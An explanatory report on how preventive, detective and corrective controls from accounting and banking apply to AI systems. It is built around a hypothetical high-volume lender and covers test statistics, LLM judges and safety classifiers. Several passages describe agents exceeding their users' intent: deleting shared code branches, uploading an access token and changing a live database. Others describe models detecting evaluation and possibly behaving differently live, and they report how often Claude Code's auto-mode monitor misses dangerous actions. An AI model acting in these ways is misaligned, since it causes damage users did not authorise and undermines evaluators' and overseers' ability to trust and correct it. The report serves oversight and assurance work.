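# How organisations keep AI systems fair and safe in operation: preventive, detective and corrective controls

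## What a control is, and how the idea reached AI

A control is a rule, mechanism or procedure that an organisation uses to keep a risk within a stated limit. A second signature on a large cheque is a control, and so is a monthly comparison of a firm's books with its bank statement. Accountants developed the general theory to keep financial statements reliable. Banks later extended it to the statistical models behind lending and trading, and organisations that run artificial intelligence (AI) systems now use it to support claims that those systems are fair or safe.

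A property is a measurable claim that an organisation makes about how a system behaves in use. For example, "In any month, no more than 2 in 100 of our chatbot's answers misstate our refund policy" is a property, whereas "Our chatbot is accurate" is too vague to measure.

Assurance is justified confidence that a property holds, based on evidence others can check. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) traces the word to accountancy and describes assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating something about a system. Communication is necessary because customers and regulators have no assurance if only a firm's engineers know that its system works. Assurance is not a guarantee. The best-known framework for controls, *Internal Control — Integrated Framework* (2013), offers "reasonable" but never absolute assurance, because people make mistakes, managers override rules,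 staff collude and outside events intervene. It was written by the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a joint body of five associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives.

### A lender with a million decisions a day

A hypothetical lender uses an AI system that makes 1,000,000 decisions a day, or nearly 12 a second if they are evenly spread. The system approves or refuses loan applications, raises and lowers credit limits, and places holds on payments that look fraudulent. The lender claims that approval rates are similar across groups of applicants and that at most 1 decision in 100,000 is seriously wrong, such as a baseless hold that stops a customer's rent payment. That error rate would still allow up to 10 seriously wrong decisions a day, or 3,650 a year.

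Neither claim can be tested until someone puts a number on "similar" and decides which mistakes count as serious. A control objective, the measurable statement that a control serves, settles these points by specifying the metric, the limit, the population and the time window. The lender also needs a tolerance, the largest departure from the objective that it will accept without acting.

The two properties also differ in whether a single decision can reveal a problem. With enough information, a reviewer could tell whether one payment hold was seriously wrong. A gap in approval rates exists only across many decisions, so nobody can see it in one refusal.

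### Preventive, detective and corrective controls

Accountants sort controls mainly by when they act. A preventive control acts before a decision takes effect. COSO gives the example of an accounts system that compares the unit price on each invoice with the price on the purchase order. The system approves the invoice if the two agree within a set tolerance and otherwise flags it for investigation. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (Emett, Eulerich and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI tool that matches entries between two sets of accounts. The tool posts a match automatically only when its confidence exceeds a validated threshold and the match breaks no policy, and it leaves everything else to a person.

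Detective controls find errors or changes after the system or its users have made their decisions. In a small company, a salesperson may need the power to alter prices in the computer system, but could abuse it. COSO suggests that someone outside the sales team periodically review the changes. Emett and colleagues give an AI example in which a legal team used a generative tool to find termination clauses in supplier contracts. Quarterly monitoring showed that a vendor's update to the text-recognition software had made the tool worse.

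A corrective control stops the cause of an error, repairs its effects and prevents a repeat. A shop that has charged customers twice fixes the till, refunds the money and adds a check to the daily closing routine. In the contracts case, the legal team went back to the earlier software version within 24 hours, which was fast but only stopped the cause. If the update arrived just after a quarterly check, the tool could have misread clauses for almost three months, and Emett and colleagues do not describe anyone rereading the contracts from that time. The lender would have the same problem, because restoring last week's model would stop new wrongful refusals but would not reverse the earlier ones.

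COSO's 2013 framework defines only preventive and detective controls, with no separate corrective type. It treats the action someone takes to avoid or correct a problem as the critical part of both. This suits a ledger, where correcting a wrong entry before publication undoes most of the damage. It fits less well when each decision affects a person, because repair then becomes a separate job with its own staff and deadlines. Writers on AI tend to treat correction as a separate type. Emett and colleagues tell organisations to design preventive, detective and corrective controls for each significant risk. Stanford Law School's *From Principles to Practice*, a catalogue of 48 AI controls, lists kill switches and rollback mechanisms as corrective.

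Prevention usually gets priority where there is a choice, because it leaves nothing to undo. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which sets the control standards for federal agencies, added this emphasis in the latest revision of its *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025). But a preventive control has to catch a bad decision as it arises, and it protects only the decisions it covers. COSO gives the example of a purchasing manager who reviews every purchase over $1 million. The review limits the damage from large errors but does nothing about small ones, whereas an automated price comparison covers every order. Similarly, if the lender's senior staff signed off each loan above $100,000, they would not see the hold on a $900 rent payment.

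### Design and operation

A control can fail in its design or in its operation, and US auditors test for each separately. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of listed companies, and its standard *AS 2201* covers audits of controls over financial reporting. Under this standard, an auditor tests design effectiveness, meaning whether a control would meet its objective if it worked as intended. The auditor also tests operating effectiveness, meaning whether the control worked as intended and whether the person running it had the authority and competence to do so.

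Suppose the lender sends every application on which the model's confidence is below 90% to a human reviewer. If the model is sometimes wrong even when its confidence is 90% or higher, the rule will miss those errors however well it is run, because the flaw is in its design. A well-designed control can still fail in operation, for example if a software release switches the rule off for a weekend or the reviewers have no power to overturn the model. An auditor may spot the design flaw by reading the rule and tracing a case or two through it. To find the weekend outage, the auditor needs records from across the period, which auditors ordinarily sample.

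The PCAOB accepts that a control can operate effectively even if it sometimes deviates from its design. At the lender's volume of a million decisions a day, a check that runs on 99.9% of decisions skips 1,000 a day. If 1 decision in 10,000 would be seriously wrong without the check, and the skipped decisions are a random sample, about one serious error gets through every ten days. If the check tends to skip odd cases, such as applications with unusual documents, the number could be far higher. So the lender needs to know which decisions the check skipped as well as how many.

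### From accounting to banking to AI

COSO published its original framework in 1992. According to FM magazine's *Newly released COSO framework a fresh look at internal control* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission accepted it as a basis for the statements on internal control that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires. The 2013 edition kept the core definition. Internal control is a process, carried out by an organisation's board, managers and staff, that provides reasonable assurance about three kinds of objective: effective operations, reliable reporting and compliance with the law. COSO divides the process into five components and attaches 17 principles to them:

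- The control environment (principles 1 to 5) covers ethical standards, board oversight, lines of responsibility, competent staff and accountability. At the lender, a named executive would own the credit system and have the authority to stop it.
- Risk assessment (6 to 9) means setting clear objectives, working out what could defeat them, considering fraud, and watching for changes that could upset the controls.
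- Control activities (10 to 12) are the individual controls, including those over technology, and the policies that put them into practice.
- Information and communication (13 to 15) gets reliable information to the people who need it, inside the organisation and outside.
- Monitoring activities (16 and 17) check whether all five components are working, and report deficiencies to someone who can fix them.

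Preventive and detective controls appear in only one of COSO's five components. Much of the rest concerns who is responsible, what people know, and whether anyone listens when they report a fault. COSO considers a system of internal control effective only if all five are in place, keep functioning and operate together.

Banking extended the idea of a control to models. In April 2011 two US bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which bankers know by its Federal Reserve letter number, SR 11-7. They defined models as quantitative methods that turn input data into estimates, and identified two sources of risk. A model may contain errors, or people may use a sound model for something it doesn't suit. Their remedies included limiting a model's use, monitoring its performance, and adjusting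 or revising it over time, which come close to preventive, detective and corrective controls. They also asked for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed people with the incentive, competence and influence to get a model changed.

Models also changed what a control compares. An accounts clerk can immediately check the price on an invoice against the purchase order. But when a model estimates that a borrower has a 3% chance of default, no document in the file shows whether the estimate is right. The Federal Reserve and OCC therefore told banks to compare models' outputs with actual outcomes as they came in, and to review each model at least once a year.

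On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is looser in several respects. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and banks can vary how often they validate a model according to its purpose, its method and how often it changes. Supervisors will not criticise a bank solely for ignoring the guidance, although the agencies can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. The guidance does not cover generative AI or agentic AI (systems that carry out multi-step tasks).

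COSO had published the guidance on generative AI by Emett and colleagues two months earlier, in February 2026. An earlier COSO publication had covered software robots that follow fixed rules. The new one covers systems that generate text, images or code and can act on other software, though Emett and colleagues note that its principles often apply to other kinds of AI too. They keep all five components and all 17 principles, writing that "GenAI doesn't change that foundation; it changes the terrain". They also sort the uses of generative AI into eight types by what the system does, from extracting data to forecasting and working alongside people.

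Emett and colleagues base their recommended controls on the characteristics of generative AI. Its outputs are probabilistic and can be wrong while sounding sure, so controls should treat them as claims that need validation. Models, prompts and data sources change often, which means risk assessment and monitoring have to be continuous or nearly so. Generative AI also scales easily, multiplying errors and bias along with useful work, and controls should stop a small error from spreading through a whole process. Because the technology is easy to adopt, staff can start using a tool that nobody has approved, so an organisation needs controls over who may build, deploy and use these systems.

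The fifth characteristic is that generative AI can help to govern generative AI, as Emett and colleagues think it can. For example, several independent models could check one another's outputs for inconsistency, bias or drift. Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, its behaviour or the link between its outputs and real outcomes. Such checking seems plausible when there is too much work for people to handle. How much it helps depends on whether the models make different mistakes, and Emett and colleagues report no measurements of this.

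Emett and colleagues suggest that the meaning of a "control failure" may have to change from a single pass or fail to a set of acceptable ranges for accuracy, bias, data leakage and other qualities. This would alter the foundation only modestly, since auditors already accept controls that deviate now and then. The bigger difference is in what is being controlled. A bookkeeper who finds a wrong entry expects to trace it to a slip or a fraud, whereas the lender's 10 permitted errors a day can occur with nothing broken and nobody at fault. COSO's framework can probably accommodate this, because it has always allowed for tolerances. But COSO's position that the foundation stands is supported only by professional judgement and short illustrative cases, and there are no measured results yet from organisations that have tried the approach.

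### What the model takes for granted

Accounting controls assume that work consists of transactions someone can count and inspect one at a time, an assumption their designers had little reason to question. To make sure that no sale goes missing, COSO suggests numbering the approved orders and checking that staff have processed every number. An auditor doing what the PCAOB calls a walkthrough follows a transaction from its origin to the financial records. The lender can also number its decisions and inspect them individually, which works fairly well for its claim about serious errors but not for its claim about approval rates. An auditor could follow a refusal from application to letter, find every step in order, and learn nothing about the gap between groups. When an AI agent reaches a decision through forty searches, calculations and drafts, any of which might contain the mistake, someone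 also has to choose what to count.

Another assumption is that procedures are stable. COSO treats a transaction as valid if it happened and followed prescribed procedures. If a procedure stays the same, testing it in June gives good evidence of how it will work in October. But conditions can change, and the PCAOB requires every audit report on internal control to warn that such changes may make controls inadequate in future. In a traditional accounts department, these changes are occasional. With generative AI, as Emett and colleagues point out, models, data and prompts can change rapidly and sometimes without visible notice. A supplier's update could alter how the lender's system treats self-employed applicants while the lender's written procedure stays the same.

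The assumption that fits the lender least well is that there is time to act between an error and the harm it causes. COSO defines a detective control as one that discovers a problem after the initial processing "but before the ultimate objective has concluded", and in accounting that conclusion is typically the publication of the accounts. A wrong entry made in January can be corrected in March, before publication, without misleading investors. In one case described by Emett and colleagues, an AI process failed to record a monthly expense after a supplier switched to quarterly bills. The month-end review caught the omission, which led only to a slower close and an adjustment the following month.

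The lender's customers have no such grace period, because a payment hold can harm them within an hour. If a faulty update made 1 decision in 1,000 seriously wrong, the lender would make 1,000 such decisions a day, a hundred times its limit. A monthly review could come after 30,000 of them, and even a review at the end of the first day would come after 1,000.

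## Turning safety into a measurable objective and establishing it before launch

Two managers could apply the lender's limit of 1 seriously wrong decision in 100,000 to the same month's decisions and disagree about whether the system had met it. One might count a payment hold that staff lifted within ten minutes, and the other might not. The lender should define "seriously wrong" before it tests anything, because people who have already seen the results can usually find a definition under which the system passes.

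### From "safe" to a control objective

The first step is to define the harm. "Seriously wrong" could mean that the system made a mistake or that a customer suffered from one. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether an AI system may operate, separates the two because staff or software can stop a failure before it hurts anyone. Harm can also occur without a failure, for example if the lender's policy on holds is too harsh and the system follows it perfectly. The lender might count as harm any baseless hold that lasts more than 30 minutes, and any refusal or credit limit cut based on false information.

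The next step is to choose the metric and the unit it applies to. If a system runs exactly at a limit of 1 serious error per 100,000 decisions, a customer who is the subject of 200 decisions a year has roughly a 1 in 500 chance of at least one serious error that year. The lender as a whole is almost certain to have one on any given day, and would meet a target of "no serious errors today" about once in 60 years.

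The limit should reflect how much harm the lender is prepared to cause and able to repair. For some failures, such as showing one customer's account to another, the only acceptable number may be zero. Srivastava calls a claim that such a failure will never happen categorical, and a single violation refutes it. Testing can never prove a categorical claim, so the claim needs a mechanism that blocks the failure whatever the model does.

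The lender has to allow for chance when it chooses the window and tolerance. A system running exactly at the limit makes 10 serious errors a day on average, but more than 10 on about four days in ten. Over 30 days it makes 300 on average, and the total exceeds 330 by chance only about one time in 25. A 30-day window with a tolerance of 30 extra errors would cause few needless investigations. On its own, though, it would let the system make 300 errors in one afternoon, so the lender might add a daily ceiling of 20, which a system at the limit would exceed about once in 600 days. These figures assume that the lender finds every serious error, but in practice it has to estimate the total from complaints and from samples that staff review.

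Finally, someone has to own the objective and have the power to act on it. The difference between a vague objective and a usable one then looks like this:

- Vague: "Our credit system makes safe and reliable decisions."
- Usable: "In any 30-day period, no more than 1 in 100,000 automated decisions on personal accounts is seriously wrong, as our written definition describes. The head of credit operations owns this limit. She must investigate if the estimated total passes 330 in 30 days or 20 in one day, and she can stop the system."

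### The rule of three

Before launch there are no live decisions to count, so the lender has to rely on tests. Suppose it runs *n* independent test cases and the system handles all of them correctly. The system may be very good, or it may have been lucky. If its true failure rate is *p*, it passes any one test with probability 1 − *p* and all of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

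(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives this formula for small medical trials. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives the shortcut *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reporting operations with no complications. A surgeon with 60 such operations can rule out only a complication rate above about 5%. Drug-safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

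To support a limit of 1 in 100,000, the lender needs about 300,000 clean tests. For looser limits, Srivastava calculates that 29 clean tests support 1 in 10, 299 support 1 in 100 and 2,995 support 1 in 1,000. The system could process 300,000 cases in about seven hours at its normal speed, but if a reviewer needs five minutes to grade each one, grading them all would take 25,000 hours, or roughly 14 years of one person's work.

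The result is a bound on the failure rate. A system that fails on average at least once in 100,000 decisions has at most a 5% chance of completing 300,000 tests without a failure. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the system is safe. That probability would also depend on how safe the lender had reason to think the system was before testing.

Measuring a rare failure rate takes many more tests than setting an upper bound on it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes about 10 million runs. When they saw no failures in a million runs, they reported an upper bound of 5.3 in a million. This is higher than the 3 in a million given by the rule of three because they used a stricter 99% interval.

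Requiring zero failures also rejects many good systems. If the lender's system has a true failure rate of half the limit, 300,000 tests will produce 1.5 failures on average, and the system will get through them without a failure only 22% of the time. The lender could allow one failure in about 474,000 tests, or two in 630,000, and still support the same limit. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends planning for a true rate of about half the limit and choosing a test size that controls both the risk of approving a bad system and the risk of rejecting a good one. If the lender set those risks at 5% and 20% respectively, it would need roughly 1.95 million tests and could allow 12 failures.

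Before testing starts, the lender must choose the size of the test and the number of failures it will allow. If it sees a failure at test 200,000 and keeps testing until the results are good enough to pass, it has given the system extra chances, and the 5% no longer holds. If it fixes the fault instead, it has a new system and must restart the count.

### Where the inference breaks

**Test cases may not match real use.** Suppose self-employed applicants account for 10% of the lender's live decisions but only 1% of its test cases. The system makes a serious error in 1 in 5,000 of their cases and none elsewhere, so its live error rate is 1 in 50,000, twice the limit. A test of 300,000 cases would include 3,000 self-employed applicants and have about a 55% chance of finding no serious errors. If self-employed applicants made up 10% of the test cases, that chance would fall to about 0.25%.

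Such mismatches are common. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* notes that organisations often start with a stock of test cases that does not follow the pattern of real use. Public benchmarks reflect a particular firm's customers even less closely. *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a testing strategy from the consultancy Thoughtworks, warns that a model at the top of a coding leaderboard may still break a financial firm's compliance rules. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, says that some models have detected that evaluators were testing them. Such a model might behave differently once it is live, a problem that better sampling cannot solve.

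The mix of cases matters because failures tend to cluster. Kim and colleagues varied the names and numbers in school maths problems and gave the variants to three small language models. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of one model's failures came when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7.

Testers can also exploit this clustering. Kim and colleagues repeatedly shifted their sampling towards inputs that had caused failures, then weighted each failure by how common its input was in the original mix. This cut the number of runs needed for a given precision by a factor of 156 in the best case, though often by a factor of less than five. They used maths problems, which have known answers and a known range of inputs, whereas the lender would first have to work out how common each kind of application is, and a mistake there would distort the estimate.

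**Dependent cases.** If the lender creates its 300,000 tests by making 100 slight variations on each of 3,000 applications, the variations on each application may pass or fail together. If they always do, the lender has only 3,000 independent tests, which support a limit of 1 in 1,000. An AI agent's steps are also dependent, because each step depends on the earlier ones. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) points out that this breaks the independence assumption behind standard statistical bounds. The lender should therefore treat an agent's forty steps on one application as one test.

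When an agent can retry a task, the risk implied by a clean test record depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task, such as acquiring its own computing resources. Evaluators divide the task into milestones and start the agent at each one. Suppose the agent fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, this record supports a completion risk of at most 1% over 169 attempts, with 97.5% confidence. If the agent keeps its progress, the record supports the same limit over only 10 attempts. The lender would face this problem with a fraudster who must pass four checks and can retry the last one without repeating the first three.

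**Imperfect grading.** Since people cannot cheaply grade 300,000 cases, the lender may use a second AI model as a judge. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show how the judge's mistakes move the pass mark. If the true limit is *α*, the judge flags a share *TPR* of real failures and wrongly flags a share *FPR* of good decisions, then a system exactly at the limit will have this share of its decisions flagged:

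*α′* = *FPR* + (*TPR* − *FPR*) × *α*

A judge that catches 90% of serious errors and wrongly flags 1% of good decisions would, in 300,000 cases, flag about 3,000 decisions by a perfect system and about 3,003 by a system at the lender's limit. Chance alone typically moves the count by about 50, so the test cannot distinguish between the two systems. Feng and colleagues' method also allows for uncertainty about the judge's error rates, but their main illustration uses a failure limit of 25%, whereas at the lender's limit of 1 in 100,000 false flags far outnumber real ones.

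The judge is more useful as a filter. If people check all roughly 3,000 flagged cases and find no serious error, the only remaining gap is the 10% of errors that the judge misses. The lender can allow for that by running about 333,000 tests instead of 300,000, and people spend about 280 hours checking cases instead of 25,000.

The 90% figure is the weak point, because the lender needs many known serious errors to measure it, and the judge must catch new errors at the same rate as the known ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends measuring a judge's error rates on cases that people have labelled and using them to correct its scores. But those rates may differ between the systems being judged. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) scored judges on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On biology questions,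 the same judge scored 0.38 when grading one model's answers and 0.09 when grading another's. If the lender replaces its model, it should also recheck the judge.

**Outputs that vary between runs.** Badagi and colleagues stress that the same input can produce different outputs on different runs. The rule of three can still apply if each test uses a new case and a fresh run, because the failure rate then includes variation between cases and between runs. But a single pass is weak evidence about a particular application, since a case that fails 1% of the time will pass one run 99% of the time. The error rate also depends on the settings. Kim and colleagues took a majority vote over as many as 24 answers, which filters out occasional slips. If the lender tested that way but used single answers in live operation, its test would understate the error rate.

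### When the evidence lapses

A test result applies only to the system and conditions that the lender tested. If the lender finishes its tests in March and in April gives the system a new tool for looking up applicants' employers, the March results apply only to the earlier version. A supplier can cause the same problem by updating its model without telling the lender. According to *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, even a formal guarantee about agents keeps only its structure after a model update, and developers must measure its probabilities again. Results can also become outdated while the system stays the same, because a recession or an advertising campaign changes who applies.

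Repeating every test after every change would be safe but expensive. An alternative is to write down in advance which changes undo which results. Srivastava, an independent researcher, proposes an Evidence Validity Register for this purpose as part of R-BED, which stands for Risk-Based Evaluability Design. Each entry ties a piece of evidence to a claim, an exact configuration and a period. The lender's entry might contain:

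- Claim: no more than 1 in 100,000 automated decisions is seriously wrong.
- Evidence: 300,000 clean tests, which the lender completed on 2 March.
- Configuration: the versions of the model, prompts and controls, the tools available, and permission to hold payments of up to $5,000.
- Conditions: US personal customers, with the mix of applications that the lender received in January.
- Triggers: a new model version, a new tool, wider permissions, business customers, or a self-employed share above 15%.
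- Dates: review by 1 June, expiry on 1 September.
- Owner: the head of model testing.

Each entry also declares how heavily the evidence depends on each component. When a component changes, a default table gives the effect:

| Size of the change | If the component is critical to the evidence | If it is relevant | If it is peripheral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Review | No effect | No effect |
| Minor change | Retest | Review | No effect |
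| Major change | Invalid | Retest | Review |

"Review" means that a person confirms the evidence still holds. "Retest" means that the evidence supports the existing approval until a stated deadline, but cannot support any new decision until someone repeats the test. If the evidence becomes invalid, the claim goes back to "unresolved". R-BED does not permit full deployment while a claim about a high-consequence harm is unresolved. An approval to operate cannot outlast the evidence it depends on. An entry that lists no dependencies needs a retest after any change bigger than a patch, which discourages people from leaving the dependencies blank.

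Srivastava applies the register to an invented customer-service agent that issues refunds. After a major change of model, one of four pieces of evidence becomes invalid, one needs a retest, one needs a review and one is unaffected. The example shows that people can follow the rules, but its results are also invented. Srivastava acknowledges that R-BED is a proposal nobody has validated in practice, and lists the cost of keeping such records among the open questions.

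The register's weakest point is probably that it relies on the size of a change. Badagi and colleagues note that small differences in a prompt can produce very different outputs, yet under the default table a prompt patch has no effect on evidence for which the prompt is only "relevant". Srivastava acknowledges that the table does not track the combined effect of many small patches, and suggests that organisations set a cumulative limit. The lender could instead judge a change by how much it alters the system's behaviour on a fixed set of cases, provided it has recorded how the system behaved before.

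### The baseline for monitoring

That record is the baseline. For the lender, it would include the shares of approvals, refusals and holds, the spread of the model's confidence scores, the proportion of cases sent to human reviewers, and the mix of applicants. It would also include approval rates by group, which the lender needs for its fairness claim. Badagi and colleagues recommend keeping a set of known cases and rerunning it continuously. Because outputs vary, the lender should run the set several times on the unchanged system to measure how much the results differ between runs.

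Serious errors make a poor baseline because a test that finds none gives the lender only an upper bound on their rate. The true rate could rise tenfold, from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000, and still be consistent with the test results. Changes in the rate of common events are much easier to detect. If the system places holds on 2 in every 1,000 decisions, the lender should expect about 2,000 a day, and if only chance affected the total, it would fall within about 90 of that on 19 days out of 20. A day with 2,400 holds would stand out at once, although someone would still have to find out whether the extra holds were mistakes or a response to a real increase in fraud.

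A baseline from testing also reflects the artificial conditions of the test. Rao and colleagues argue that organisations need measurements after launch partly to confirm that a system works as expected in real use. The lender could take a second baseline from its first few weeks of live decisions, but it should first review a sample of those decisions closely, because any mistake the system was already making would look normal when compared with that baseline.

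## Preventive controls: limits applied before a decision takes effect

Suppose tests show that, without checks, the lender's system would make about 400 seriously wrong decisions a day, 40 times its limit of 10. The lender can try to improve the model, and it can also add checks that decisions must pass before they reach customers. Each check compares a proposed decision, or the information behind it, with a rule, then lets the decision through, stops it or sends it to a person. To meet the limit, the checks together must stop at least 390 of the 400 bad decisions without blocking or delaying too many of the 999,600 good ones.

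### Filters on inputs, outputs and actions

An input filter checks information before the model uses it. The lender might use one to reject an unreadable payslip, or an application containing text meant to instruct the AI. An output filter checks the model's output before anyone acts on it, and might stop a refusal letter that cites a missed payment that isn't in the customer's file. Emett and colleagues describe a communications team whose AI assistant put undisclosed financial forecasts into a draft letter to shareholders. The team then set the assistant to block unpublished figures unless the investor relations department had validated them.

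Some filters apply fixed rules, and others are classifiers, models that sort material into categories such as harmful and harmless. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs one classifier on users' requests and another on Claude's answers. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for language models, summarises the published results. On 10,000 synthetic attempts to get past Claude's safeguards, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computing. The next version refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month, and Anthropic says it needs roughly 1% more computing.

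A cascade saves computing by screening everything with a lightweight classifier and passing only what it flags to a stronger one. The stronger classifier can correct wrongful blocks, but cases that the first one misses never reach it.

Anthropic checks the actions of Claude Code, its programming agent, in two stages. In "auto mode", a classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions so that the user does not have to. Anthropic keeps a log of incidents in which agents went further than their users intended. One agent deleted branches of shared code after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third attempted changes to a live database.

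gu-log (2026) reproduces Anthropic's test results for auto mode, and besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a stress test from outside the company:

| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions missed | Legitimate actions wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first stage only | 6.6% of real cases, 1.8% of synthetic data leaks | 8.5% |
| Anthropic, both stages | 17% of real cases, 5.7% of synthetic data leaks | 0.4% |
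| Outside stress test | 81.0% | 19.8% |

In Anthropic's tests, the second stage removed most of the wrongful blocks but let through about one in nine of the real dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. Together, the two stages missed 17% of the real dangerous actions, but the tests included only 52 of these, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

The outside test used 128 scenarios based on four routine maintenance jobs, such as restarting a service. The scenarios varied in how specific the instructions were, how risky the task was and how much damage an action could do. The filter missed 115 of 142 dangerous actions, according to labels that an AI judge assigned and people helped to verify. The reported rates imply that 51 of those 115 never reached the third tier of checks, so improving that tier would not have stopped them.

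These results can all be correct, because a filter's miss rate depends on the cases it is given. The lender therefore cannot assume that a supplier's figure will hold for its own cases. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for several types of customer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that auto mode matched or beat manual approval on every measure, including in a study with 1,053 paid testers. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, points out that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous actions. He still prefers it to asking people to click "OK" every few steps, because they soon stop paying attention.

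### What a second filter adds

If one filter misses 5% of serious errors, it lets through 20 of the lender's 400 a day. The lender could add a second filter that also misses 5% and let either of them block a decision. The share that gets past both is:

share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses

If the filters' mistakes are independent, the second misses 5% of what the first missed, so together they miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, or one serious error a day. But the same cases may be hard for both filters. If the second misses half of what the first missed, together they miss 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5%, or 10 a day, which uses up the lender's allowance.

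Testing the filters separately cannot distinguish these situations, because the new filter misses 5% of errors overall in both. In the second situation, it misses half of the errors that got past the first filter and about 2.6% of the rest. The lender has to run both filters on the same set of known errors and count the errors that both miss. In a set of 1,000, it should expect two or three if the filters are independent and about 25 if they overlap this much. Filters are more likely to overlap if they use the same underlying model, training data or customer records. A filter that compares the refusal letter with the customer's file may add more than a second classifier reading the same letter.

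Wrongful blocks also add up when either filter can stop a decision. At the lender's volume, a filter that wrongly blocks 0.5% of decisions stops about 5,000 legitimate ones a day, and two could stop nearly 10,000. The first filter catches only 380 serious errors a day, so a reviewer will find a serious error in about one in 14 of the cases it blocks.

These blocks can be serious errors, because the lender's definition includes any baseless hold of more than 30 minutes. If 1 in 500 of the 5,000 wrongful blocks delayed a payment for that long, they would account for 10 serious errors a day. In a milder accounting example from Emett and colleagues, a misconfigured currency setting made a matching tool flag so many good matches as exceptions that the monthly close ran two days late.

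The lender can make a filter less strict, but the filter will then miss more errors. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, recommends adjusting a classifier's threshold to balance wrongful blocks against missed errors. The proceedings also warn that wrongful blocks can affect some groups more than others. Classifiers trained on data in which the names of social groups often appear in abuse may flag neutral comments that mention those groups. The rate of wrongful blocks could therefore be much higher for some customers than the overall rate of 0.5%.

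### Confidence thresholds

A confidence threshold uses the model's own estimate of how likely it is to be right. COSO's account-matching tool, for example, posts a match automatically only if its confidence score is high enough, and sends the rest to a queue with enough context for a person to judge each one.

This works only if the confidence scores are calibrated, so that, for example, about 98% of the matches scored at 98% are correct. Suppose the tool posts 10,000 matches a month, all with scores of at least 98%. If the scores are calibrated, at most about 200 should be wrong. If the tool is overconfident and only 93% of these matches are correct, about 700 will be wrong, and reviewers who see only the queue will never find them.

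Emett and colleagues therefore call for a *validated* threshold. A company can validate a threshold by checking a sample of the matches that score above it against the correct answers. The score need not be a true probability. If 98% of matches with scores above 0.7 turn out to be correct, 0.7 can serve as the threshold, because the company has measured how often matches above it are right. But if right and wrong matches receive similar scores, no threshold will separate them.

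An average can also hide poor calibration for one group. The lender might find that 99% of decisions above its threshold are correct. If self-employed applicants account for a tenth of those decisions, accuracy could be 95% for them and 99.4% for everyone else.

*Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (2026) tested software that checks whether photographs meet the international rules for travel documents. Adding a simple statistical layer to the software's scores cut the share of acceptable photos it wrongly flagged from 14.5% to 4.8%. That share fell further when the software could request another photo instead of deciding when a result was uncertain. Under one rule, wrongful flags fell to 2.7%, with 9.6% of photos needing a retake. Under another, they fell to 1.5%, with 7.3% needing a retake.

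Part of that improvement arises because the researchers did not count people as wrongly flagged when they had to replace a perfectly good photo. Work has also shifted to human reviewers. If the lender sent 7.3% of its decisions to people, they would receive 73,000 cases a day. At five minutes each, that is about 6,100 hours of work a day, and this estimate does not account for how well tired reviewers would do it.

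A queue of that size pressures managers to lower the threshold. Emett and colleagues call this danger "threshold creep", in which a company automates more and more, perhaps through changes that each look harmless. They recommend that several people approve any change to the threshold, that the company keep the evidence, and that staff sample decisions afterwards to confirm that accuracy has not fallen.

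### Limits on authority

Filters and thresholds are used to separate good decisions from bad ones. A limit on authority restricts how much harm the system can do even when nobody can tell which decisions are bad. The lender might let its system hold payments of up to $5,000 but not larger ones, lower credit limits but not close accounts, and read credit files but not edit them. The control checks the proposed action, its amount and a running total of recent actions, then permits the action, refuses it or refers it to someone with more authority.

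A limit on each action does not restrict the total. Ten thousand holds of $900 would all pass a $5,000 limit, so the lender also needs to limit the number of holds per hour. Its system normally places about 2,000 holds a day, or 83 an hour. If an update made the system hold every payment, it would reach a cap of 200 an hour in less than 20 seconds at the lender's average rate of decisions. Without the cap, it could place more than 41,000 holds in the first hour.

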